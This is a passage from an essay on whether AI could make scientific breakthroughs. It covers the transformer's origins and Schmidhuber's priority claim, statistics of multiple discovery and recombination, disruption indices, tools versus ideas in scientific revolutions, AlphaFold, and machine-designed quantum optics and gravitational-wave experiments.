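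Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence and convolution. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so they added a vector of sines and cosines to each token to mark its position. They also replaced the single attention operation with eight smaller ones in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Separate heads can pick out different relations, whereas a single average blurs together information from different words.

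Each block of the transformer applies attention and then a small two-layer network to every position. Each of these steps has a residual connection around it, followed by layer normalisation. The model has six encoder blocks, which process the source sentence, and six decoder blocks, which generate the translation. The decoder blocks also attend to the source, and a mask hides later words from them during training. The paper took dot-product attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and the division into encoder and decoder from earlier work. Its own contributions were the scaling by √*d*, the multiple heads, this arrangement of the block, and the removal of recurrence and convolution. Many later models changed the arrangement by moving the normalisation to before each step, as Raschka explains in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*.

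The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with human translations. In the table below, an ensemble is a combination of several trained models, and the last column gives the researchers' estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training.

| System | English to German | English to French | Operations (German) |
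|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and the big model in three and a half days. The German results are clearly better than any earlier ones. The French results are more mixed. The base model did worse than all the earlier systems, and the big model's score is 41.0 in the paper's text but 41.8 in its table. The lower figure would put the big model slightly behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

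In ablations, researchers change one part of a system at a time to see how much it matters. The base model scored 25.8 on a separate German test set. It lost 0.9 points with one head instead of eight, 2.1 with two layers instead of six, and 1.2 without dropout. Learned position vectors did about as well as sines and cosines. If using one head lost as much on the main test, the model would still have matched the best earlier ensemble, so multiple heads probably do not explain most of the improvement. No ablation removed the √*d* scaling, the residual connections or the normalisation.

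### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

In June 2026 Schmidhuber, in *Munich 1991*, called his fast-weight system of March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer". The mathematical basis for this is a derivation by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. Without the softmax and the scaling, attention adds up each value *v* multiplied by its score *k* · *q*. Because matrix multiplication can be regrouped,

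Σ *v*(*k*ᵀ*q*) = (Σ *vk*ᵀ)*q*.

The bracket on the right is a table of weights. Each token adds the product of a value and a key to the table, which is Schmidhuber's *a* × *b* rule. In the example with the dog, the left side is 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 2). On the right, the table has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the query (2, 2, 0, 0) also gives (4, 2).

The equivalence has been useful. A fixed-size table can hold only *d* associations without mixing them up, so Schlag and colleagues designed an update rule that corrects old associations as well as adding new ones. Researchers still develop such models, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) cites work on hybrids that combine them with ordinary attention.

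But the equivalence does not cover the 2017 transformer. Softmax applies an exponential to each score separately, which prevents the regrouping, so a transformer has to keep every key and value. The 1991 experiments also squashed each fast weight to between 0 and 1 after every update, and the derivation works only without that step.

Another objection is that a match between two formulas, noticed in 2021, does not show that anyone had the later idea in 1991. Schmidhuber's paper was about binding values to variables, and it presented the multiplication rule as a way to save output units. In slides from January 2017, five months before the transformer, Schmidhuber (2017) described fast weights as a separation of storage and control. The transformer paper cites his work with Hochreiter on recurrent networks but nothing on fast weights.

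The connection was partly recognized before the transformer, however. Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, and Ba and colleagues pointed out the link between fast weights and attention in 2016, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes. Schmidhuber also explicitly aimed to do without recurrence. The subtitle of his article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* calls the method an alternative to dynamic recurrent networks.

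LeCun complained to Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber wants people who have "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replied that priority in science depends on facts such as publication dates. By that standard, he has a strong claim to linear attention without normalisation and a much weaker one to the transformer. His formula, like Linnainmaa's version of backpropagation, was in print for many years before it had much effect, so an AI system that could only rediscover the formula would not have been close to inventing the transformer.

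### A recombination or a bet

In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), reviewers disagreed about how novel the transformer was. One wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves" but praised how they were combined. Another called the transformer "an entirely novel architecture".

A systematic search might have found the transformer. By the end of 2016, a program could have taken attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers from the literature. It would also have needed the option of leaving components out, which is among the easiest operations to automate. ByteNet and a model from Parikh's group had already performed well on some tasks without recurrence. At 12 hours per base model, 100 machines with eight GPUs each could have tested 1,000 designs in five days, and Google was already running automated architecture searches.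 The design also did not have to be exact, since models with 4 to 32 attention heads scored within 0.4 points of the base model.

That estimate benefits from hindsight, because it assumes somebody had already chosen 1,000 designs that included the transformer. The search would also have had to train each design properly. One reviewer reimplemented the model and reported that the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far the weights move at each step, "seems to really matter". The simple training method that worked for recurrent networks seemed to fail on the transformer. A program that trained every candidate in the usual way might therefore have discarded the best one.

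The note on contributions in "Attention Is All You Need" fits the idea of a bet better. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence before the team evaluated "countless model variants", and a later rewrite of their code greatly improved the results. The team had a reason to expect success, because attention suits parallel hardware and connects distant words directly. But the bet was smaller than the usual story suggests, because several groups had stopped treating recurrence as essential.

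Google's code history and notes from 2016 and 2017 could help decide whether the transformer came from a bet or a search. They would support the bet if they showed that early models without recurrence did worse than recurrent ones and the team carried on because of its argument about hardware, and the search if they showed that the design came from trying many variants.

Researchers could also start from a recurrent translation system with attention and change one component at a time until they reached the transformer. They would try different orders and train every intermediate design with the settings that were standard in 2016. If scores rise steadily along some route, a program that kept only improvements could have followed it. If every route passes through worse designs, a program would have needed a reason to keep designs that scored worse. To limit hindsight, the researchers should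 choose the components by a fixed rule, such as taking the most cited techniques published before 2017.

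## Simultaneous discovery and the statistics of recombination

AlexNet and the transformer are only two inventions, and people study them because they succeeded. Sociologists and data scientists have studied much larger samples to find out how breakthroughs usually arise. Their oldest evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed natural selection.

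Such cases suggest an argument that AI could make breakthroughs by searching through combinations of existing parts. The evidence is much stronger for the argument's first claim, that breakthroughs are such combinations, than for its second, that a thorough search would find them. The reasoning for the first is that if people who did not communicate reached the same breakthrough, it did not depend on a thought that only one person could have had. They must have worked from things they shared, such as published results, instruments and familiar problems. If the second claim is also true, an AI system that knows the literature and searches fast enough could find the next breakthrough.

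### Lists of multiples

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. Four astronomers, including Galileo, independently discovered sunspots in 1611. George FitzGerald and Lorentz independently found the same way of saving the ether theory. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, though nobody can know in advance what it will be.

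Robert Merton, a pioneer of the sociology of science, later collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* he described discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He thought the discoveries that needed special explanation were those with a single discoverer, which he called singletons. Many singletons may only look single, because rivals give up when they see that someone else has published. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can treat any singleton as a multiple that publication cut short. Merton saw this difficulty, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

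### How many multiples chance would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a simpler explanation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of the 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that all of them miss a particular apple is (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. More generally, if ideas have an average of *μ* discoverers each and chance alone decides who finds what, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that an idea has exactly *k* discoverers:

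*P*(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵘ/*k*!, where the exponent of *e* is −*μ*.

The table compares the prediction for *μ* = 1 with Merton's cases.

| Discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | cannot be observed |
| 1 | 368 | not collected |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

In the Poisson model, people find 632 of the 1,000 ideas, and 264 of those have more than one discoverer. About 42% of discoveries are therefore multiples, although nobody in the model has special talent and no idea becomes easier to find at a particular time. The psychologist Simonton summarises two tests in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that the Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's data and in the 1922 list. A year later he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare explanations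 based on chance, individual genius and the spirit of the age. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the age.

If the model is right, multiples are poor evidence of inevitability, because the same process that produces them also leaves 37% of the available ideas undiscovered. But the 37% is a guess, because lists of multiples contain no ideas that everybody missed. Simulations with different assumptions about how scientists communicate can produce the same mixture of doubles and triples but different numbers of undiscovered ideas.

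The model also fits badly at the bottom of the table, where it predicts fewer than one case and Merton had eleven. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found more large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts in Merton's data, in Simonton's later collection of 1,434 cases, and in two modern datasets. A likely reason is that some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose half of all ideas have an average of 0.2 discoverers and the other half 1.8. The overall average is still 1, but now 49% of ideas go undiscovered and 55% of those discovered are multiples. Crowding around popular problems can therefore increase both multiples and missed ideas.

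Price's model weakens the case for inevitability, but it cannot be used to test whether the parts of a discovery were already available. Their availability is an assumption of the model, since every apple, representing a potential discovery, is on the tree from the start.

### What counts as the same discovery

The number of multiples depends heavily on how alike two discoveries must be to count as the same. The 1922 list credits both Kant in 1755 and Laplace in 1796 with the hypothesis that the solar system formed from a cloud, although Laplace gave far more scientific detail. It also pairs Girolamo Saccheri in 1733 with Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1840 for one result in non-Euclidean geometry. Yet the compilers left out the circulation of the blood because they thought the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey were too different.

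Computers can find candidate simultaneous discoveries more systematically, but people still have to interpret them. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later research used in the most similar way. They examined 80 highly cited candidates and classified 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent, and the other 30 came from researchers who had spread one discovery over several of their own papers.

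Li and colleagues treat papers as multiples if they draw citations away from the same earlier work. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence before they built their model, so the discoveries were not independent.

Another example from Li and colleagues pairs Alan Turing with Alonzo Church. They did work independently, and in 1936 both showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. To prove this, each had to define a mechanical procedure. Church used a notation called the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent, but the logician Kurt Gödel found only Turing's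 convincing. The theorem was therefore a multiple, but the concept that persuaded Gödel was arguably a singleton, and the concept matters more to the question of new paradigms.

Strict definitions yield much lower rates than 42%. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure them:

- Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, which reveals when two teams were working on the same thing. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found independent duplicates for 2.9% of proteins.
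- In evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced the same new technical term in the same year for 197 of 3,488 terms, or 5.6%. Some of these papers may share an author.
- The US patent office once held proceedings to decide who had invented something first. Even if every one of the 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 involved a true multiple, that is only about 0.02% of patents.

In the Poisson model, a simultaneous discovery rate of 2.9% implies an average of about 0.06 discoverers per idea, with 94% of ideas undiscovered. These studies count only people who worked at nearly the same time, whereas the argument about search concerns whether somebody would eventually have made the discovery.

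### Whether somebody else would have found it

Clancy estimates this by assuming that the chance of someone else publishing an idea is the same every year. At 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10%, which he suggests might be realistic for an important idea, it is only 12%. There is some evidence that important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein used facts known before the work began to predict how many citations each protein would bring, and found that more teams worked on the promising ones.

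Periods when scientists could not communicate provide a more direct test. During the First World War, each side's citations to the other side's work fell by 85%, and the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. When it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. American mathematicians had the ability and the time, so the existence of the component ideas did not guarantee a second, independent discovery.

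Clancy infers that the main trunk of science would survive the loss of any one discoverer but that many branches would not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. A new paradigm may well begin as an idea of this kind. But several people independently invented backpropagation when hardly anyone in AI was interested in it, so even neglected ideas can be discovered more than once.

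### The adjacent possible and the urn model

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term *adjacent possible* for the molecules that do not yet exist but that a single reaction could make from existing ones. Each new molecule can take part in further reactions, so the adjacent possible grows as new molecules form. Applied to ideas, the term means everything one step away from what people already have. Once boats and steam engines existed, a steamboat was one step away, but an aeroplane still needed an engine that was both powerful and light. This helps to explain why independent discoveries of the same thing cluster in time, since several people can take the last step as soon as the missing part appears.

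Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz turned the idea into mathematics in *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties* (2014). Their model is an urn of coloured balls in which each colour stands for an idea, a word or a song. It begins with *N*₀ balls of different colours and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, which makes popular things more popular.
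3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add *ν* + 1 balls, each in a colour that is new to the urn. Here one novelty triggers the possibility of others.

Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, *ρ* is 2 and *ν* is 1. If the first draw is red, the urn gains two red balls, and because red is a novelty it also gains one green and one yellow. It now holds six balls, three of them in colours that nobody has drawn, so the chance of another novelty is one half. If the next draw is red again, the urn gains only two more red balls and the chance falls to three in eight.

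After *t* draws that have produced *n* different colours, the urn contains *N*₀ + *ρt* + (*ν* + 1)*n* balls. Of these, *N*₀ + *νn* have colours that nobody has drawn, because each novelty uses up one such colour and adds *ν* + 1. The expected rate of novelties is therefore

d*n*/d*t* = (*N*₀ + *νn*)/(*N*₀ + *ρt* + (*ν* + 1)*n*).

When *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, novelties become rare compared with draws, and the right-hand side approaches *νn*/(*ρt*), so *n* grows like *t* raised to the power *ν*/*ρ*. In the example the power is one half, so a hundred times as many draws bring only ten times as many novelties. If *ν* is larger than *ρ*, novelties keep arriving at a steady rate.

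Tria and her colleagues found that new items appear at a similarly slowing rate in the words of books, Wikipedia edits, web page tags and songs played online. But most of these novelties are small, such as hearing an old song for the first time. The urn model also reproduces the pattern with blind draws, which don't distinguish good ideas from bad ones. We therefore cannot tell from the growth curve whether the people behind the data needed insight. The model also doesn't explain where new colours come from, since its rules simply add them.

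### Measuring unusual combinations

Brian Uzzi and colleagues tested the value of recombination in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair occurred across science with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A pair is atypical if it occurs less often than chance would predict. They scored each paper on its median pair, to see how conventional it was overall, and on the most unusual tenth of its pairs.

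A "hit" in this study is a paper among the most cited 5%. About 9% of papers that were conventional overall but contained some unusual pairs became hits, compared with 5% to 6% of papers with only one of these features and about 2% of papers with neither. So unusual combinations helped most when the rest of the paper was familiar. That may be because conventional work gives an unusual idea firmer support, or because readers in an established field find such papers easier to understand and cite.

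In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. They identified technologies by the patent office's classification codes and counted a set of codes as a new combination if no earlier patent had it. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and this share stayed steady from the nineteenth century on, while the introduction of new codes slowed sharply. Invention seems to depend increasingly on recombining known technologies. However, the patent office also creates codes after a technology has appeared and applies them to old patents, so an invention that created a technology may appear in the data as a combination of existing ones.

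Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) analysed tens of millions of papers and patents in *Surprising Combinations of Research Contents and Contexts*. They trained a model to predict which keywords and cited journals would next appear together. Work containing combinations with a low predicted probability was more often among the most cited 10%, especially when scientists from one field addressed readers in a distant one. A system that proposed only the most likely next paper would therefore tend to miss the work with the most impact.

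Scores of this kind can rise simply because a paper uses a tool from another field. A biologist who uses a standard image classifier, for example, will cite computer science journals alongside biology journals, which makes the references look unusual. Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, compared AI-related papers with others among 93 million publications from 2000 to 2021. A typical AI-related paper scored 0.69 standard deviations higher on Uzzi's kind of novelty, but the most disruptive AI-related papers were no more disruptive than the most disruptive of the others.

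### The disruption index and its supposed decline

The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *n*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ the number that cite only its references. Then

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ)/(*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ).

If these numbers are 10, 2 and 8, *D* is 8/20, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, when later work cites the paper and never its sources.

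Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the CD index, a citation-based measure of disruptiveness, to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.36 to zero for papers in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 for papers in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, but many readers took the falling averages as a sign that science was running out of revolutionary ideas.

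In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that most of the decline came from errors in the data. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are zero and *D* is exactly 1. Such records were more common for older papers, and most of the original documents did have references. Park's team replied that the decline remains when they remove these records. Li and colleagues also exclude these papers and still report that the share with a positive index fell from 50% in 1965 to 20% in 2020. But incomplete reference lists can cause a milder version of the same error, and reference lists have grown longer, which tends to push the index towards zero. The size of any real decline is therefore uncertain.

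The index is especially unreliable for multiple discoveries. If two teams publish the same breakthrough, and ten later papers cite both teams and nothing older, each team's paper has an index of 1. But if one team's paper cites the other's, all ten later papers cite both it and one of its references, so its index drops to −1. Kim and colleagues found real cases of this, including the J/ψ particle, which two groups announced in the same journal issue in 1974. The groups cited each other, which moved one paper's index from 0.80 to −0.64. Across 23.7 million papers, the index did not significantly predict which had won Nobel Prizes once Kim and colleagues controlled for citation counts and their own measure. In an earlier survey that Li and colleagues describe, however, the index matched the judgments of 20 scientists about the most disruptive papers in their fields. It probably identifies some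 famous revolutions but misclassifies many others.

### Choosing among the parts

None of these databases includes the combinations that researchers thought of and rejected. If unusual published combinations often succeed, one reason may be that researchers had already discarded thousands of bad ones. The success rate of published combinations is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would do by generating unusual combinations.

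A realistic search for new combinations of ideas has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them. The database that Li and colleagues used has more than 40 million journal articles. If each contributed one idea, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ pairs and 10²² triples. A computer that assessed a million combinations a second would need about 25 years for the pairs and more than 300 million years for the triples, and the transformer combined more than three ideas. A program may be able to learn from past papers which combinations to rule out, but Shi and Evans's results suggest that one trained to expect what usually comes next would also rule out some of the best.

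Multiple discoveries count against the view that only one exceptional mind could have made the right choice, but they are compatible with few people being able to make it. Darwin and Wallace both credited Malthus's essay on population, a decades-old work that many educated people had read. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who knew the relevant facts about animals as well as almost anyone, recalled thinking he had been stupid not to see the idea himself. Darwin and Wallace may have had a better way of choosing than Huxley, or better luck, and we cannot tell which from counting multiple discoveries.

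## Whether new tools or new ideas start scientific revolutions

Thomas Huxley had the facts he needed to arrive at natural selection, but he didn't think of the idea. In other revolutions, scientists lacked the facts until a new instrument supplied them. If new tools start revolutions, an AI system could start one by building a better instrument, simulation or predictor, but if new ideas start them, it would have to conceive the new framework itself.

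Kuhn wrote mostly about ideas. The historian Peter Galison wrote about the machines of particle physics in *Image and Logic* (1997). The book is full of diagrams of instruments and circuits, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves magnetism and machine grease*. In the title, "image" refers to devices such as cloud chambers, which make the tracks of single particles visible, and "logic" refers to electronic counters, which collect statistics on many particles. Galison argued that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history, and that breaks in them happen at different times. Physicists who change their theory usually keep their instruments, so they don't lose all their common ground at once.

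In *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), the physicist Freeman Dyson sided with Galison. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he argued that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do. Dyson counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in 500 years (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty tool-driven ones. The count is one physicist's judgement, and Freud's place in it is debatable. Dyson did not think the two views exclude each other; *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes him calling the dispute "largely a difference of emphasis".

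### Maxwell's equations, radio astronomy and Einstein's clocks

Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is a clear case of a revolution that began with an idea. In the mid-nineteenth century physicists described electricity and magnetism with separate laws. James Clerk Maxwell added a term for changing electric fields to the law relating magnetic fields to electric currents, although no experiment had shown that changing electric fields produce magnetism. Physicists already knew that changing magnetic fields produce electric ones, so in Maxwell's theory the two could sustain each other as a wave. Its speed in empty space is 1/√(*μ*₀*ε*₀), where both constants come from laboratory measurements of electricity and magnetism. The result is about 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light. The equations also implied waves of much lower frequency, which Heinrich Hertz produced two decades later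 and which became the basis of radio. Djajadikerta argues that a system trained on the measurements of Maxwell's time might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio.

Radio astronomy, by contrast, began with an instrument. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was looking for the source of interference in telephone calls when he detected radio waves from space. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, writes that the discoveries that followed produced eight Nobel Prize winners. He says these people had powerful new instruments, often of their own making, and were not testing a theory or answering a question that others had posed. But they still needed ideas to interpret what they found. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a faint hiss in their antenna. They learned what it was only after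 hearing that physicists at Princeton were looking for radiation left over from a hot early universe.

Relativity, usually treated as the model of a revolution in ideas, may belong in neither group. Einstein's 1905 paper defined "at the same time" for distant clocks. If a light signal leaves clock A at time *t*₁, reflects at clock B and returns to A at *t*₂, the clocks agree if B read (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2 when the signal arrived. Engineers were then synchronising distant clocks with electrical signals, and Einstein worked in a patent office that reviewed such inventions. The mathematician Henri Poincaré also worked on time signals. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Dyson wrote that neither the tools nor the mathematical ideas alone led the two men to their discoveries. Poincaré knew the technology and the mathematics at least as well as Einstein did, but he kept the ether, so knowing both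 cannot have been enough.

### Krauss's studies of major discoveries

*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that they consistently began with a new method or tool. In about a quarter of cases, the method or tool is itself the field, as with laser physics and X-ray crystallography. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible.

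Krauss has also studied more than 750 major discoveries. In *Predictable serendipity* he argues that new tools led to the discoveries people usually put down to luck. In *Redefining the scientific method* he reports that a quarter of the discoveries since 1900 lacked observation, experiment or a tested hypothesis, but all major discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments. According to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, 25% of the Nobel discoveries came from people who had invented the tool they used, and 47% from people who adopted someone else's. In the other 28%, the tool was the discovery.

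*Serendipity Revisited* (2026) describes the sample as all 533 Nobel-winning discoveries from 1901 to 2022, plus others from textbooks and "top 100" lists. The sample leaves out ordinary research, so it cannot show whether major discoveries use new methods more often than other research does. If every major discovery used a new method but so did 95% of all research, a project that used one would be only about 5% more likely than the average project to produce a major discovery. The sample also leaves out new tools that led nowhere.

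Nobel committees favour results that experiments have confirmed, and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. Einstein's prize cited his work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity. The textbook lists correct some of this bias, but the discoveries are also hard to classify. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) sorts Nobel discoveries by whether observation or theory came first. It counts one theory of the atomic nucleus as theory-first partly because the committee did not reward the observations that had prompted it.

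A bigger problem is that Krauss counts statistical techniques as tools. If a mathematical technique is a tool, Maxwell's revolution was tool-driven too, and it is hard to think of one that wasn't. Krauss's studies make a good case that major discoveries depend on methods, but a method can exist for decades before somebody has the idea that leads to the discovery.

### AlphaFold as a tool

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen postulated that the sequence fully determines the shape, but a typical protein has far too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. AlphaFold learned instead from structures that biologists had already measured. In *Introductory Notes*, the Google executive Manyika (2026) reports that AlphaFold's developers have released predictions for over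 200 million proteins and that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them.

For biologists, AlphaFold mainly changed where the work starts. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, can now imagine a new protein, predict how it would fold and get a head start on finding out what it does, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*. Biologists still have to work out the protein's function, because its shape does not settle that. They can also work in reverse, starting with a requirement such as binding to a particular site on a virus and designing a protein to meet it. David Baker's group does this with a model that starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step until it has a suitable protein backbone. Manyika writes that this raised the success rate of such designs by orders of magnitude.

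Manyika compares AI's arrival in science to earlier paradigm changes and treats AlphaFold as one of its defining achievements. The comparison is plausible in Kuhn's narrow sense of "paradigm", because AlphaFold is an exemplar that other researchers try to copy. AlphaFold may also have changed what biologists require of an answer. It gives a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds, so biologists who accept its answers have stopped insisting on a mechanism, much as physicists once stopped insisting on one for gravity.

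However, the problem AlphaFold addressed was about fifty years old, and AlphaFold left Anfinsen's postulate in place. Laboratory experiments supplied both the test of success and the training data. Quanta Magazine describes an article in which the computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten says the data cost about $20 billion to produce. Such a solution is normal science by Kuhn's definition, however useful it is. AlphaFold would look more like the start of a revolution if biologists began to organise their field around questions that made no sense before it.

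Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, describes AI as the latest in a line of instruments that includes the telescope and the microscope. The comparison fits AlphaFold only partly, because a telescope collects new data, whereas AlphaFold derives its predictions from existing measurements. Some of those predictions may surprise biologists, but only experiments can show whether they are correct. Dyson's argument therefore applies better to AI systems that design new instruments. Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) argues that this might be AI's most important contribution to science.

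### Machine-designed physics experiments

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, and his colleagues spent months trying to design an optical experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. He wrote a program, MELVIN, that combined standard components such as mirrors and beam splitters, and it found a design overnight. The design was asymmetric although the state was not, and Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought the group had missed it because of a bias. The experiment worked four years later. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine he felt the group could have found the design too but had not.

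Physicists later found what *Anubuddhi* (2025) calls a "hidden bridge" between such experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. In Krenn's version, each point is a path that a photon can take, each line is a pair of photons, and the line's colour stands for a property of the photons. The experiment counts only cases where every path carries exactly one photon, so the lines must touch each point exactly once. With four paths, for example, red lines might join A to B and C to D, and blue lines A to C and B to D. Only the two red lines or the two blue lines touch every point exactly once. If nothing reveals whether the photons came from the red pairs or the blue pairs, the four photons are in an entangled state that combines "all red" with "all blue".

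Representing quantum experiments as graphs is a reusable concept, because it turns a question about laboratory equipment into one about graphs. It made automated searches orders of magnitude faster than the earlier program MELVIN, according to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026). PyTheus, a later program from Mario Krenn's group, starts with a very general graph and adjusts it until it produces the desired quantum state. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to design a way to entangle particles that had never interacted, and it found a simpler arrangement than Anton Zeilinger's from 1993. Krenn was convinced that the design was wrong, but a team in Nanjing built it in 2024 and it worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

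Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, applied a similar method to LIGO, which uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. Ten optical elements already allow more than 100 million layouts, so the researchers turned the choice of layout into a choice of numbers:

1. They set up a grid of beam splitters, each with four mirrors around it. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so changing the mirrors' transparency changes the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.
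2. A simulator calculates a design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the search exploited the test by placing narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the frequencies it checked.
3. A program called Urania improves 1,000 designs in parallel. It picks better designs more often as starting points and adds a little noise so that it does not get stuck.
4. Urania also removes parts that make no difference, which makes the designs easier to understand.

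The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, even when Voyager's settings were optimised for the same frequencies. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It would detect signals from 4.1 times as far away, and so cover about 69 times the volume of space. These gains are simulated and account only for quantum and laser noise. The simplified versions with very short cavities had too much thermal noise, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer cavities.

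The researchers did extract ideas from the designs. Most of those they studied replace LIGO's single central laser with two weaker lasers that feed the arms from the side, which leaves one less thing to control. Another design, which took months to understand, sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that it probably uses principles that Russian physicists had identified decades ago but nobody had tested experimentally. He estimated that it would have made LIGO 10% or 15% more sensitive from the start.

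In these cases the program supplied a design and people worked out the concept. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate some of the conceptual work in *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models*. They trained a language model to write a short program that generates the designs for a family of quantum states, and people can read the general rule in the code. According to Gragera Garcés (2026) in *Meta-design*, some of the resulting constructions were previously unknown, though the model worked within the limits of its training.

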